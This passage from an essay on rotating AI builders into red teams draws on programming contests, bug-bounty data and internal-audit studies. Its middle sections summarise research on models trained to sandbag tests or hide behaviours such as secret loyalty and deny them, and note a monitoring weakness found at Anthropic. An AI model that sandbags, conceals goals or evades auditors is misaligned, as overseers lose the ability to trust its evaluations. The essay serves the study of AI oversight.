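Supporters of rotation reply that a separate team loses touch with the system. METR said some of the weaknesses it found at Anthropic would have been "highly non-obvious" to anyone without technical knowledge of the company's infrastructure. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for six days but could not query the model involved. They also had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. F is likely to be lower when attackers have fewer people and less access.

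A separate team may also attack things that no longer matter. AI companies often put new models into internal use, give them more tools and change how they monitor them. A red team that hears about these changes late could spend weeks breaking a safeguard that the builders have already replaced.

Builders may dismiss even good findings. Zenko met attackers who used crude methods because security staff rejected more sophisticated ones as unlike the attacks they saw every day. He also advised against letting hackers present their own results to security chiefs, since hackers can be arrogant about their skills and rude about the staff they have beaten. Superiors have also ignored accurate warnings from other separate units.

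In the invented example from the start, the permanent team and the one with visiting builders both found and honestly reported 45% of serious flaws. If isolation cut the permanent team's F from 0.5 to 0.4, even perfect honesty could not make up the difference:

0.4 × 1 = 0.40 < 0.45 = 0.6 × 0.75

Defenders of separation reasonably reply that a team can have a separate career path without being cut off from information. Charnock and colleagues point out that the US nuclear regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at each plant, and that a federal bank regulator keeps staff permanently inside the largest US banks. Anthropic has similarly promised outside evaluators desks, company laptops and continuing access. The METR employee who found the hole in Anthropic's monitoring did not need to be one of its builders to do so. People who stay on the red team can also follow a repair to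 completion and check that it still works after the system changes, while a builder on a six-month tour may have left by then.

### Capture without rotation

A separate red team still depends on the company, because management controls its budget, its access and what it may attack. Zenko said that companies often define penetration tests (authorised attacks on their own computer systems) so narrowly that the tests are pointless. Companies sometimes also tip off their staff, who then install new intrusion monitors just before the attack. Hiring outsiders doesn't remove the problem. Kalkar and colleagues write that AI companies largely decide what evaluators test, who pays them and what the public gets to see. They also note reports that some developers demand results on extremely short deadlines.

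Attackers also have a financial reason to care about the launch. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that many experts in the field own shares in AI companies, and recommends that a company's lead auditor own none of its shares directly. That rule would be hard to apply to an in-house red team if the company pays its employees partly in shares. Since Anthropic is now a public company, a red teamer who holds its stock can watch the market react to a launch or a delay.

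Permanent red teamers may even become more loyal to the builders, because someone who deals with the same builders for five years has more time to befriend them than someone on a six-month tour. Charnock and colleagues recommend replacing outside evaluators between reviews, or having colleagues who do not work inside the company check their findings. However, each new evaluator has to learn the company's systems from the beginning.

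The table gives a rough judgment of how far each route remains open without rotation.

| Route to capture | Permanent in-house team | Outside firm |
|---|---|---|
| Testing one's own past work | Mostly closed, unless the team also designs safeguards | Closed, unless the firm also advises the company |
| Loyalty to colleagues | Weak at first, stronger after years of contact | Weak on short contracts |
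| Hope of a future job | Weaker than on a tour, but builders may have better posts to offer | Replaced by hope of the next contract, or of a job with the client |
| Shared assumptions about failure | Open, because the team works under the same policies | Partly open, because the client usually sets the scope |
| Sympathy for the release date | Open, especially if staff own shares | Weaker, but the client may be impatient |

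A permanent team therefore has its clearest advantage on the first and third routes. A company could get much of that advantage by letting builders transfer to the red team permanently and forbidding them to test their old work. It may need to hire builders anyway. Charnock and colleagues consider a blanket ban on evaluators with past ties to AI companies impractical, because so few people have the necessary expertise. How much a red team would lose by excluding builders altogether depends on whether they are better than other people at breaking what they have built.

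## Whether building a system helps people break it

The most direct evidence comes from Build It, Break It, Fix It, a series of programming contests run by researchers at the University of Maryland. Teams wrote programs to the same specification, then attacked their rivals' programs. Some attackers had produced a working program of their own and some had not, so the organisers could compare the two groups.

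### The programming contests

*Build It, Break It, Fix It* (Ruef, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) reports on the 2015 contests, which drew 116 teams. Most contestants came from an online cybersecurity programme. They had just finished four courses on topics including secure software and cryptography, and had an average of about ten years of programming experience.

Each contest had three phases of about two weeks. In the building phase, teams wrote their programs in any language they liked. A program qualified if it ran properly, passed the correctness tests and wasn't deliberately hard to read. In the breaking phase, teams could download every qualifying program, including its source code, and look for defects. They had to prove each defect with a test case, and the organisers' software checked most test cases automatically against a reference version of the program. A security breach earned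 four times as many points as an ordinary bug. In the fixing phase, builders repaired the defects that attackers had found. If one repair fixed several reported defects, they counted as a single bug and the builders lost fewer points.

The spring contest asked for a tamper-proof log of who enters and leaves the rooms of an art gallery. The organisers expected some builders to encrypt each entry separately, which makes adding new ones faster but also lets an attacker copy or reorder entries without being able to read them. In the autumn, teams built a cash machine and a bank that exchange messages over a network the attacker controls. One attacker recorded a withdrawal message and sent it again, so the bank debited the account twice. Someone who has built such a system has already had to think about repeated messages and may have been tempted by the same shortcuts, which is a good reason to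 expect builders to make better attackers.

The results support this. Ruef and colleagues analysed 108 attacking teams with a linear regression, which estimates how much each factor adds when the others stay the same. Their final equation was

security bugs found = constant + 5.43 × builder + 1.22 × team members + 3.85 × autumn

where "builder" is 1 for a team that had qualified in the building phase and 0 for any other team, and "autumn" is 1 for the autumn contest. Teams that had qualified as builders therefore found about 5.4 more security bugs than other teams of the same size in the same contest. The standard error was 2.1 and the p-value 0.012, so if building made no difference, a gap at least this large would turn up about 12 times in 1,000. A team would have needed four or five extra members to gain as much.

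Parker, Hicks and colleagues (2020) added a 2016 contest in the longer journal version, *Build It, Break It, Fix It*. Teams in that contest built a server that stores data for several users and controls who may read or change it. The builders' advantage shrank but did not disappear.

| | 2015 contests | With the 2016 contest added |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking teams | 108 | 141 |
| Qualified as builders | 93 | 115 |
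| Tried to build but did not qualify | 12 | 18 |
| Did not try to build | 3 | 8 |
| Extra security bugs that builders found | 5.4 | 4.0 |
| 95% interval for that number | 1.2 to 9.6 (from the standard error) | 0.1 to 7.9 |
| p-value | 0.012 | 0.045 |
| p-value for builders' advantage in total attack score | 0.127 | 0.119 |

The comparison group is very small. In 2015 only 15 attacking teams had not qualified as builders, and 12 of those had tried and failed. Ruef and colleagues acknowledge that these teams may have been weaker programmers. They may also have been less committed to the contest. Either difference would produce a gap even if building taught teams nothing about breaking. No organiser chose at random which teams would build first, which would be needed to rule out these explanations.

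Ruef and colleagues also tried every combination of their chosen factors and published only the model that fitted best. This is a common way to keep a model simple, but it tends to make the effects of the remaining factors look more certain than they are. With the 2016 contest included, the lower end of the confidence interval for the builders' advantage is close to zero.

The overall effect is modest too, though its exact size is unclear. The usual measure is

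f² = R² / (1 − R²)

where R² is the share of the variation between teams that the equation explains. By convention, 0.15 is a medium effect. Ruef and colleagues give f² as 0.035, which would mean that building, team size and the choice of contest together explain only about 3% of the variation. That seems too low to fit their other numbers. In an ordinary regression, the builder term alone would imply an f² of at least (5.43 / 2.116)² / 104, or about 0.06. (The 104 is the number of teams minus the four numbers that the equation estimates.) Parker and colleagues report an R² of 0.20 for the enlarged data. Even on that figure, four fifths of the variation comes from something else.

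Builders also had no statistically significant advantage in total attack score, which includes ordinary bugs as well as breaches of security. They were estimated to score higher, by about 1,500 points in 2015, but the standard error was nearly 1,000. Building may help mainly with finding security flaws, or the total may be too noisy to show a benefit.

For a red team, the way the organisers counted bugs is a bigger problem. They could not tell automatically whether two breaches exploited the same weakness, so in 2015 they accepted at most one privacy breach and one integrity breach against each program. A team that used one attack on five programs could score five bugs. A bug also counted the same whether or not other teams had found it. The extra bugs may therefore come from only one or two extra ideas, which rivals without a working program may also have had. A red team mostly wants flaws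 it would otherwise have missed, and the contests don't measure whether builders find more of those.

The contests also test only the ability to find flaws, which is the first step in dealing with them. Software judged most of the reports, and the rules fixed the value of each type of bug. Attackers gained points by exposing the builders' mistakes, so they had no reason to go easy on a rival, and nobody had to decide whether a flaw was bad enough to delay a launch.

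Finally, the builders attacked other people's programs, so the results provide no evidence about engineers who test their own work, the situation that most worries opponents of rotation. The closest equivalent at an AI company would be an engineer who built the safeguards for one product and then attacks another team's safeguards. Supporters of rotation can therefore accept a ban on engineers testing their own work and still cite all the contest evidence.

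The contests are a much better guide to attacks on the software around a model than to the search for strange behaviour in the model itself. Filters, monitors and sandboxes are ordinary software, and people make familiar mistakes when they write them. A model's behaviour comes from training, and it may surprise the model's builders as much as anyone else.

### What builders notice and what attackers learn

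The flaws in the contest programs suggest where builders might have an advantage. For *Build It, Break It, Fix It Contests*, Votipka, Fulton and colleagues (2020) spent six months examining 94 of the programs and 866 successful and attempted attacks on them. They identified 182 separate vulnerabilities and sorted them by cause.

About 40% of the security flaws came from leaving out a necessary protection. Another 39% came from misunderstandings, where a team tried to protect its program but chose a bad method or used a good one wrongly. One team, for example, picked a software library that automatically checks for tampering, then switched the check off. The remaining 21% were simple mistakes, such as a missed step.

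Votipka and colleagues rated misunderstandings as hard to find significantly more often than the other types of flaw. To find one, an attacker often had to work out exactly how the developer had approached the problem and know the algorithm or library well. A builder's experience should help most here, since someone who has struggled with the same library knows how people get it wrong. But contestants exploited misunderstandings about as often as missing protections, even though misunderstandings were rated harder to find. Simple mistakes were the easiest to exploit, and attackers exploited all but one of them.

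A builder's experience could be a handicap when looking for missing protections. In 45% of the programs, the team had left out a protection that the specification implied but did not mention. In the gallery contest, most people would realise that a secret log needs encryption. The log also needs a separate check for tampering, since an attacker can sometimes alter encrypted data without reading it, but this is less obvious. A team that didn't think of this check for its own log probably wouldn't notice that a rival's log lacked it, which is the blind spot that opponents of rotation expect.

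Researchers could test this with the contest records, which contain the program each team wrote and the flaws that team reported in other programs. They could check whether teams that left a protection out of their own code also failed to notice when it was missing from a rival's. Neither the regression nor the study of vulnerabilities includes that comparison.

More experience does not seem to solve the problem. Votipka and colleagues found no relationship between the vulnerabilities teams introduced and their earlier security training or years of development work. Many teams had just taken courses that discussed all the necessary protections, and most of these teams still got the less obvious ones wrong.

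For an earlier interview study, *Hackers vs. Testers* (2018), Votipka and other colleagues asked 25 hackers and software testers how they find flaws and how they developed their skills. Parker and colleagues, some of whom worked on the interviews, take the lesson to be that people get better at finding vulnerabilities through direct experience of many different ones, either by discovering them or by seeing specific examples. Twenty-five interviews can't show how large the effect is, but the explanation fits the contests, where lectures alone seemed to help little.

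A builder's narrow experience of failures can complicate the case for rotation. A builder who has spent three years on one safeguard knows it very well but may have seen only a few kinds of failure. A permanent attacker has probably seen many more kinds, in many systems. On a six-month tour, the builder might spend the first few months acquiring that variety of experience. Early on, the builder will be most useful as a source of knowledge about the system, preferably alongside an experienced attacker who can use that knowledge.

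### Whether new testers find new flaws

Rotation also brings new people into the red team, and they might find new flaws because they are new. Companies that buy penetration tests face a similar choice. They can keep a firm that already knows their systems, as OpenAI prefers to do, or hire another in the hope that its testers will try something different. The firms have a commercial interest in which option companies choose, so records from bug bounties (standing offers to pay anyone who finds and reports a flaw) are better evidence.

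In theory, bringing in new people should help find more bugs. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) starts from an older idea that compares software testing to evolution. Each tester's skills and habits lead them to use the software in a particular way, which exposes some bugs but not others, just as an environment puts pressure on some genes but not others. Once a tester has found the bugs that suit their approach, the rest are much harder for them to find. A new tester is like a change in the environment, and can expose bugs the previous one missed.

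Maillart and colleagues tested the idea on 35 public programmes run through HackerOne, a website that connects companies with bug hunters. They found that

bugs found ∝ (number of people enrolled)^1.10

so a programme with twice as many people would find about 2.14 times as many bugs. Each person, however, found only a limited number in any one programme. The chance of getting to a particular bug fell roughly in proportion to k^−1.85, where k is the bug's place in that person's sequence of finds. By this rule, a person's tenth bug in a programme is only about 28% as likely as their fifth. When Maillart and colleagues counted each person's bugs across all programmes, the equivalent figure was about 48%. People kept finding bugs by moving on to other targets.

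Some of that difference arises because anyone who joins several programmes can build up a higher total. The data are also harder to interpret because bug hunters are paid only for what they find. Maillart and colleagues found that existing programmes received fewer reports when new ones opened. A hunter who leaves after five bugs may have run out of ideas or may have seen easier money elsewhere, whereas a salaried red teamer would keep looking.

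The number of reports also falls as a programme ages, roughly in proportion to t^−0.4, where t is the time since launch. A programme that received 40 reports in its first week would receive about 10 in its 32nd. Maillart and colleagues recommend that companies focus on recruiting new people instead of trying harder to keep those who have already done well. They criticise Uber, which used its bounty programme to select and hire a small group of security experts. The data suggest that each hunter adds something different, so hiring the best hunters would probably not make up for losing the others.

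Security reports on two web browsers show that insiders and outsiders find different things. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023) examined 25,358 valid reports on Chromium, the open-source project behind Google Chrome, and 6,066 on Firefox. The researchers could tell in nearly every case whether a report came from inside or outside the organisation. In both browsers, the two groups' reports differed significantly in the type of weakness, the part of the browser, the severity and the programming language. In Chromium, insiders most often reported code that reads or writes beyond its allotted memory, while outsiders most often reported code that uses memory after the program has given it up.

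The difference comes partly from where people look. In Chromium, 79% of outsiders' reports concerned publicly released versions, against 50% of insiders' reports. Google's insiders also have early access to the code and run their own automated tools. With so many reports, even a small difference can be statistically significant. Still, outsiders did more than repeat the insiders' work, and they reported more of the critical flaws than insiders did.

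Different people seldom reported the same flaw. In released versions of Chromium and Firefox, a second person reported only about 9% of each browser's flaws. This suggests that searchers find different things, though repairs also limit repeat reports, because nobody else can find a flaw once developers fix it. Developers took about 81 days on average to fix a flaw in these versions of Chromium and about 74 in Firefox, so other people had some, but limited, time to find the same flaw.

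Atefi and colleagues also looked at flaws that malicious attackers had exploited. There were only 37 in Chromium and 18 in Firefox, too few for firm conclusions. In Firefox, bug hunters reported relatively few flaws in the component that attackers exploited most often. So a company can bring in many new people and still miss what real attackers look for.

The bounty data strongly support bringing new people into the search, but they don't show that builders are better than other newcomers, such as outside contractors or red teamers from other companies. Engineers who rotate in bring both a new perspective and inside knowledge, so a company should not credit the inside knowledge with benefits that any newcomer would bring. It could test how much the inside knowledge adds by bringing in some builders and some outsiders for equal periods and comparing their results.

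AI companies may also need new people less than the bounty data suggest. Their systems change every few months, so permanent testers regularly face a partly new target. Maillart and colleagues advise bounty programmes to draw attention to major updates because changed code gives even experienced hunters something they haven't seen before.

### Whether access can replace experience

In the programming contests, attackers who had built a working version of the program found more security flaws than those who had not, even though all of them had the full source code of every program. This is some evidence that a company may still need builders on its red team even if it gives outsiders everything that builders can see. If building caused the difference, it taught the attackers something they could not get from reading the code. The advantage may only have been a head start, though. Builders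 had already spent two weeks with the specification, and an attacker who had spent those two weeks studying it might have done just as well.

Full access has advantages, but it doesn't replace blind testing. Parker and colleagues describe earlier research in which several teams wrote the same web application. The researchers then tested each version with automated attacks that didn't use the code and by having people read the code. The two methods were effective in different ways, so a company that wants good coverage should use both.

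The evidence from AI is less encouraging about access. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, describes a contest to detect sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test of ability. Sandbagging could lead a company to release a dangerous model with too few safeguards. One group of three or four people prepared five models. Two sandbagged, and the other three were harmless but had odd habits that might look suspicious. Another group of the same size had to work out which were which. An earlier auditing game by Marks and colleagues (2025) inspired the contest but did not include harmless models made to mislead the investigators.

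The investigators first spent 160 person-hours on the models. They could question the models, read transcripts of earlier tests and examine internal activity, but could not train the models. They classified only one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly accusing all three harmless models. They then had another 80 person-hours in which they could also train the models. This helped them catch the sandbagger they had missed, but they still classified only two of the five correctly, fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from coin tosses.

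More access therefore helped, but not nearly enough. The investigators had plenty of evidence but could not tell which of it mattered. The harmless models' odd behaviour misled them, and measurements of internal activity produced false alarms as well as correct warnings. The people who had trained the models would have recognised the odd behaviour immediately.

That comparison is unfair to the investigators, since the other group had planted the habits and was trying to fool them. At an AI company, usually nobody plants a flaw, and builders may not know it exists. But builders do know about many harmless oddities. If a model has started to use double negatives because of a strange batch of training data, a builder can save the red team a week of investigating it. This reduces false alarms, and builders will stop paying attention to a red team that raises too many.

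Taylor and colleagues warn that one team of investigators and ten models, including those from a practice round, are too few to calculate reliable success rates. The contest also had no investigators who had experience building the models but didn't know the secret. The contest shows that capable people can remain confused even with good access, but not that a builder with the same access would have done better.

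A larger experiment, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), used an AI agent as the investigator. The researchers trained 56 models, each to have a hidden behaviour and deny it when asked. There were 14 behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. The researchers trained each behaviour into four models, combining two kinds of training data with two methods of teaching the model to deny it. They then gave the agent various sets of tools to find the behaviour, and it succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right. The agent made 16 attempts on each model with each set of tools, or 896 attempts per set.

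The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time when it could only have an ordinary chat with the target. The best tools had a second AI model write many varied prompts for the target, which raised success to between 51.6% and 58.0% without needing access to the target's internals. Tools that did use the internals helped less. They improved results on some models and made little difference on others, and one technique meant to push the target towards honesty reduced success to 22.3%.

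Access to a model's internals is not always useful. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced good evidence on their own but did not help an agent run a whole investigation. Sometimes the agent hardly used the tool. At other times it could not separate useful evidence from noise, or it had the right evidence but failed to draw the right conclusion.

The most useful inside information may have been how each model was trained. Some models had learned their behaviour from documents that described it, and others from conversations that demonstrated it. The best tool found the behaviour more than 80% of the time in models that had learned from documents. The better tools gave much smaller gains on models that had learned from conversations, and these gains largely disappeared when the models had also had the stronger training in keeping quiet. Some tools that worked on the easy models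 made the agent worse on the hard ones. Someone who knew how a model was trained would have a better idea of which tools to try and how far to trust a search that found nothing, but that information can be written down in one sentence.

### What automated search leaves for people

Software can now try far more attacks than any group of people, which changes what a builder can contribute. In the 2015 contests, about a quarter of the attacking teams used advanced tools, such as programs that feed a target large numbers of unusual inputs. Ruef and colleagues found that these tools gave no significant benefit. The tools mostly caught crashes and similar general faults, while the security flaws in the contests usually came from bad design. Today's AI agents can read code and plan an attack, so that result doesn't show what automated search can do now.

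What the software looks for still depends heavily on its instructions. Sheshadri and colleagues tested several tools, including Petri, an AI agent that expands short written instructions into long test conversations. They used its 106 standard instructions, which deal largely with opportunities for serious sabotage. An investigating agent that could read Petri's results did slightly worse overall than one working without Petri. It found excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 attempts, compared with 17 without Petri, but found a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64, compared with 60.

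The instructions had drawn attention to some behaviours at the expense of others. A builder who suspected that a batch of training data had made a model too deferential could write a few instructions about deference, and the software could turn them into hundreds of conversations. The best tools in the experiment also accepted plain-English hints about what kind of prompts to generate. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) likewise reports that what automated auditors draw out of a model can depend on the context they are given.

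Hints make builders' knowledge more valuable, because software can test one good suspicion in many ways. They also weaken the argument for long tours, since a builder can write down a suspicion in an afternoon and go back to work. The company would still need tours to use knowledge that builders can't put into a hint, and to teach builders how to attack.

People may also be needed to interpret the results. The agent had difficulty separating evidence from noise, and somebody who knows the system well might do better, but Taylor's human investigators had the same difficulty. Sheshadri's team did not compare the agent with human investigators. Their agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that much stronger ones have since overtaken, so newer agents may not fail in the same ways. The success rates are a poor estimate of what the leading companies' own systems can do.

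A company could find out fairly cheaply how much its builders help find flaws. It could run the same automated search on a new model four times: with no hints, with hints from permanent red teamers, with hints from outsiders who have read the internal documents, and with hints from builders. Each group would get the same amount of time, and the company would count only serious flaws that the other searches had missed. If the builders' hints did no better than the outsiders', the company would have little reason to move builders into the red team to find flaws. If they did much better, it could then test whether builders who join the team for several months find more flaws than their hints alone do.

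## Whether expecting to return softens the findings

A builder on the red team may find more flaws than anyone else there and still play them down. Accounting researchers have studied a similar temptation among internal auditors for more than a decade.

Internal auditors are employees who test their own company's accounts, look for fraud and check whether staff follow the rules. They report to the head of internal audit, who normally answers to the audit committee, a group of board members who oversee the accounts. Many large firms also use internal audit as a management training ground, placing people there for a few years and then promoting them into management.

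Estimates of how many companies rotate staff through internal audit vary widely. *The Effect of Using the Internal Audit Function* (Messier, Reynolds and colleagues, 2011) puts the figure at over half of companies that have internal auditors. *Can Using the Internal Audit Function as a Training Ground for Management* (Eller, 2014), a doctoral dissertation, cites one survey in which 23% of respondents said their audit staff rotate into other positions, and another in which 65% of respondents from Fortune 1000 firms reported the practice. Companies do this because auditors see the work of many departments and learn why controls matter, and because senior managers have time to assess a possible successor. Some companies hire people into audit with a promise of promotion. Others send existing managers there for three to five years before they return to a higher post.

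An auditor in this position, like a builder on a red-team tour, spends a limited time looking for the employer's failures and may soon work for someone whose department they criticized. Eller quotes an example from Richard Chambers, then president of the Institute of Internal Auditors. An auditor will move to a business unit in a year, but nobody has decided which one. The auditor has just examined the unit they most want to join and has some critical findings. Chambers asks, "Do you report them or sit on them?"

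Red teaming leaves more room for leniency than auditing does. An auditor compares what a company did with a known standard. Accounting rules define when a purchase counts as an asset and when as an expense, so an auditor who finds a wrong entry can point to the rule. A red teamer often looks for failures that no rule describes, and must then argue about how serious they are. The forensic experts who leaned towards the side that hired them did so more on the test that left more to their judgment, so red teamers may well soften their findings more than auditors do.

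The audit experiments also provide no evidence about F, the chance of finding a flaw, because the researchers gave the auditors the facts of a case and asked only how they interpreted them. The experiments mainly concern R, the chance of an honest report.

### Companies that rotate their auditors

The main study of real companies is *Rotational Internal Audit Programs and Financial Reporting Quality*, by Christ, Masli and colleagues (2015). They interviewed 11 heads of internal audit and two audit committee chairs about how rotation affects a company's accounts, then tested the ideas that came up on company data. Companies that rotated their internal auditors had lower financial reporting quality than companies that did not, and the difference was statistically significant, though not necessarily large.

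Financial reporting quality is how faithfully a company's accounts describe its business. Nobody can observe it directly, so researchers look for signs of trouble. A common one is abnormal accruals:

accruals = profit − cash from operations

abnormal accruals = actual accruals − accruals expected for a company of that kind

A company that makes a sale in December and is paid in March has an accrual in between, which is normal. If its accruals are much larger than those of similar companies, managers may have stretched the rules to raise reported profit. Other researchers count misstatements, which are errors in the published accounts, or material weaknesses, which are serious gaps in the controls meant to prevent such errors.

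All these measures describe only the final outcome. Poor accounts may mean that the auditors missed the errors or kept quiet about them, or that managers ignored their warnings. The result from Christ and colleagues fits the fear that ambitious auditors go easy on management, but it would look the same if rotating auditors were worse at the job.

There is some reason to suspect that inexperience weakens the findings of rotating staff. *Internal Audit Competency and Financial Reporting Quality*, which uses LinkedIn data to follow the careers of individual internal auditors, reports that companies whose audit staff had more experience and education had fewer misstatements and material weaknesses. Rotation keeps experience low because people leave at about the time they have learned the work.

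Messier and colleagues found evidence on the other side in an experiment on external auditors, who work for independent accounting firms and decide how far to rely on a client's internal auditors. The external auditors considered rotating internal auditors less objective than career ones but no less competent. Fee records are consistent with this, since external auditors charged more to companies that used internal audit as a training ground, presumably because they trusted the internal work less and did more of their own. But these are external auditors' opinions, and they could be wrong about the rotating staff's objectivity, competence or both.

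The safeguards that Christ and colleagues tested may help separate the two explanations. Several reduced the harm, including steady leadership or supervision of the audit department, oversight by the audit committee, and oversight and direction by management. An AI company could copy the first by putting a permanent head in charge of visiting builders. Closer direction from management should make the harm worse if the whole problem were that auditors wanted to please management. Its benefit makes more sense if part of the problem was that newcomers didn't know what to look at.

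The comparison also can't show that rotation caused the poorer accounts, because companies chose whether to rotate. Fast-growing companies may rotate staff because they need new managers, and may also have messy accounts, which would produce the same pattern even if rotation did no harm.

*Internal Audit Quality and Financial Reporting Quality* (2016) surveyed 189 heads of internal audit at Fortune 1000 companies and found that a department's competence and independence improved the accounts only when it had both. The study measured competence by the average hourly cost of the department's resources. It measured independence by whether the audit committee or management had more influence over the department, whether the department was a management training ground, and whether outside providers did much of the work.

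We would expect this if the chances multiply, as F and R do. Suppose a company's visiting builders raise F by 0.1. If R is 0.9, the company gets honest reports on another 9 flaws in every 100, but if R is 0.5, it gets only 5. A company therefore gains less from skilled attackers if it gives them reasons to keep quiet. However, the training ground was only one of three threats to independence in the study, so we can't tell from the result how much harm rotation does by itself.

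Rotation may also weaken follow-up after a report. Eller describes a survey of 119 heads of internal audit in which departments with rotating staff were less likely to take part in following up a fraud. An auditor who is about to leave has less reason to start work that will take a year to finish, as would a builder in the last month of a tour.

Newer research from Oman has a stronger design but is further from the subject. *Investigating the role of interchangeable auditor positions* studies accounting firms that switched between the internal and external audit of the same client, using 1,092 company-years between 2005 and 2020. It compares changes at clients where a firm switched with changes at other companies, which removes many of the fixed differences between companies. The quality of a company's reported earnings fell when its former internal audit firm became its external auditor,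 and rose when its former external auditor took over the internal audit.

The researchers attribute the fall to financial ties and the rise to knowledge that the firm brought with it. So whether a move helps or harms can depend on its direction. But both jobs in Oman involved checking accounts, and the movers were firms with fees at stake rather than employees with careers, so the result doesn't show that companies should send attackers to work with the builders instead of the reverse.

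### Experiments on ambitious auditors

In an experiment, the researcher decides which auditors expect a management job, which avoids the problem that companies choose whether to rotate. In the earliest experiment, *Is the objectivity of internal audit compromised* (2013), Rose, Rose and Norman gave 74 internal auditors a case in which management wanted an aggressive policy on revenue recognition, the rules for when a sale counts as income. A company that counts its sales too early looks more profitable than it is. Auditors who expected to move into senior management were more likely to support the policy than those in a company that did not use audit as a training ground.

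In *An Experimental Investigation of the Interaction Effect of Management Training Ground*, Hoos, Messier and colleagues (2018) varied whether participants worked in a training ground and also whether they reported to management or the audit committee. The 79 participants, all experienced internal auditors from the gaming industry, considered a large investment on which management and the committee disagreed. Each participant rated the investment's risks and then made a recommendation.

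Among auditors in a training ground, those who reported to management gave risk ratings closer to what management wanted than those who reported to the committee. Without a training ground, the reporting line made no significant difference to the ratings. Auditors in a training ground also made more favourable recommendations about the investment, which management also wanted.

The researchers were surprised by the remaining result, which was that auditors gave the audit committee more favourable recommendations than they gave management, even though the committee was the sceptical party. Perhaps the auditors saw themselves as presenting the company's case to the board, or thought the committee was too cautious and needed persuading. Either way, the reporting line affected risk ratings and recommendations differently. A red team also makes both kinds of judgment when it rates a flaw's severity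 and advises on a launch, so a change that makes one more honest may not improve the other.

In both of these cases, an auditor could sincerely believe that the aggressive policy was within the rules or that the investment was sound. Eller wanted to know whether the prospect of a management job could also discourage people from reporting fraud, which is plainly wrong. Participants read about Payton Landry, a fictional senior internal auditor at a plastics manufacturer. Landry finds entries that record expenses as assets, which inflates the company's profit, and the finance chief seems to be responsible. The entries have escaped every audit for three years, and Landry feels certain that nobody else knows.

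Landry was a career auditor in half of the story's versions and, in the rest, a management trainee who would move into a senior post within months. The fraud raised profit by either 1% or 30%. Eller assigned the versions at random and asked participants how likely Landry was to tell the head of internal audit, and how likely they would be to do so themselves. The table gives the average answers of the 156 people in the analysis.

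| Likelihood of reporting the fraud | Landry is a career auditor | Landry is about to join management |
|---|---|---|
| Landry, fraud worth 1% of profit | 88.5% | 79.7% |
| Landry, fraud worth 30% of profit | 91.4% | 76.2% |
| Landry, both sizes together | 90.0% | 77.8% |
| The participant in Landry's place, both sizes together | 98.0% | 98.6% |

The gap of about 12 points in Landry's likelihood of reporting is highly significant (p < 0.001). The standard deviation within the two groups was about 17 points, so the effect size is

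d = (90.0 − 77.8) / 17.1 ≈ 0.71

That is not far below the largest bias among the forensic experts, which was 0.85.

But the two numbers measure different things. The forensic experts scored real case files, whereas Eller's participants guessed what somebody else would do. Researchers often ask about a third person because people exaggerate their own virtue, and the answers in the last row of the table are too close to 100% to be informative. The answers about Landry may still reflect a low opinion of ambitious colleagues rather than how those colleagues behave, and the forensic experts also thought that other people were the biased ones.

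Eller's participants had some relevant experience. Nearly half ran an internal audit department, and 78% worked somewhere that had moved internal auditors into management. They were also an unusual group, since only 157 people answered of the 2,844 Eller's email could have reached.

The experiment is a weak test of whether people soften the most serious findings most. The prospect of a management job reduced Landry's expected reporting by 15 points for the large fraud and 9 points for the small one, but the difference between these reductions could easily be chance (p = 0.25). A larger reduction for serious findings would be worrying in a red team, where the worst flaws are the ones that delay launches.

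Participants also rated how urgently Landry would feel the need to report. They expected more urgency from a career auditor who found the large fraud than from one who found the small fraud. For the management trainee, the ratings did not differ significantly between the two frauds. The evidence that career path changed the effect of the fraud's size again fell short of the usual standard (p = 0.08). If the effect is real, it would be a problem for a red team, because a tester who reports a flaw honestly but waits two weeks may do so after the model has launched.

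The latest of the experiments, another dissertation, found no harm from using internal audit as a management training ground. In *The Effects of Internal Audit Management Training Ground and Reporting Relationships*, Chacko (2020) asked experienced internal auditors in the United States and India to rate the risk of fraud and of weak controls in an invented company. Some played auditors bound for management and others played career auditors, reporting either to the chair of the audit committee or to the finance chief. Chacko expected the career auditors to be more cautious, but the ratings did not differ significantly by career path. Neither the reporting line nor adjusting for other characteristics of the participants changed that result.

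It isn't obvious how to reconcile this with the other experiments. Ambition may matter most when managers make their wishes plain. Rose's auditors knew that management wanted the aggressive policy, and Hoos's knew that it wanted the investment. An auditor who rates the risk of fraud in general may have nobody to please. Landry's case differs from both, because reporting the fraud means accusing the finance chief. Alternatively, the effect may be real but modest, so that some experiments would miss it.

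The prospect of a management job can probably soften an auditor's judgment. Three of the four experiments found this effect, and chance differences between the groups are unlikely to explain all three results. But each experiment used a short written case, and no participant had a real promotion to lose. The effect could be much stronger in real work for that reason, or weaker because professional standards and colleagues keep people honest.

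### Calculation or wishful thinking

Auditors might soften their findings deliberately, because they have worked out that it benefits them. They might also do so without noticing, through motivated reasoning, which is people's tendency to reach the conclusions they would like to reach. A company can reduce the incentive to soften findings by promising that a critical report won't affect anyone's next job, but that promise has less effect on auditors who believe they are already being fair.

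Eller tried to separate the explanations by asking how strong Landry's personal duty to report was. The average rating was above 6.9 out of 7 in all four versions of the story. Eller concluded that auditors know their duty and may choose to neglect it when a management job is at stake, which supports calculation as the explanation.

The conclusion goes further than the data, because a question can't detect a difference between groups when almost everyone gives the highest possible answer. Another of Eller's results fits badly with calculation as an explanation. Participants rated how likely Landry was to suffer personally for reporting the large fraud, and the averages were 3.1 for the career auditor and 3.3 for the management trainee, again out of seven. The difference was well within chance (p = 0.57). If participants thought that Landry would keep quiet to protect a promotion, they should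 have rated the trainee as more likely to suffer.

Eller also cites research finding that corrupt judgment usually comes from unconscious bias rather than deliberate dishonesty. The audit experiments don't contradict this. A company that rotates its red teamers should therefore assume that most of them will believe their own severity ratings, but that this won't make the ratings reliable.

### Who reads the report and who controls the next job

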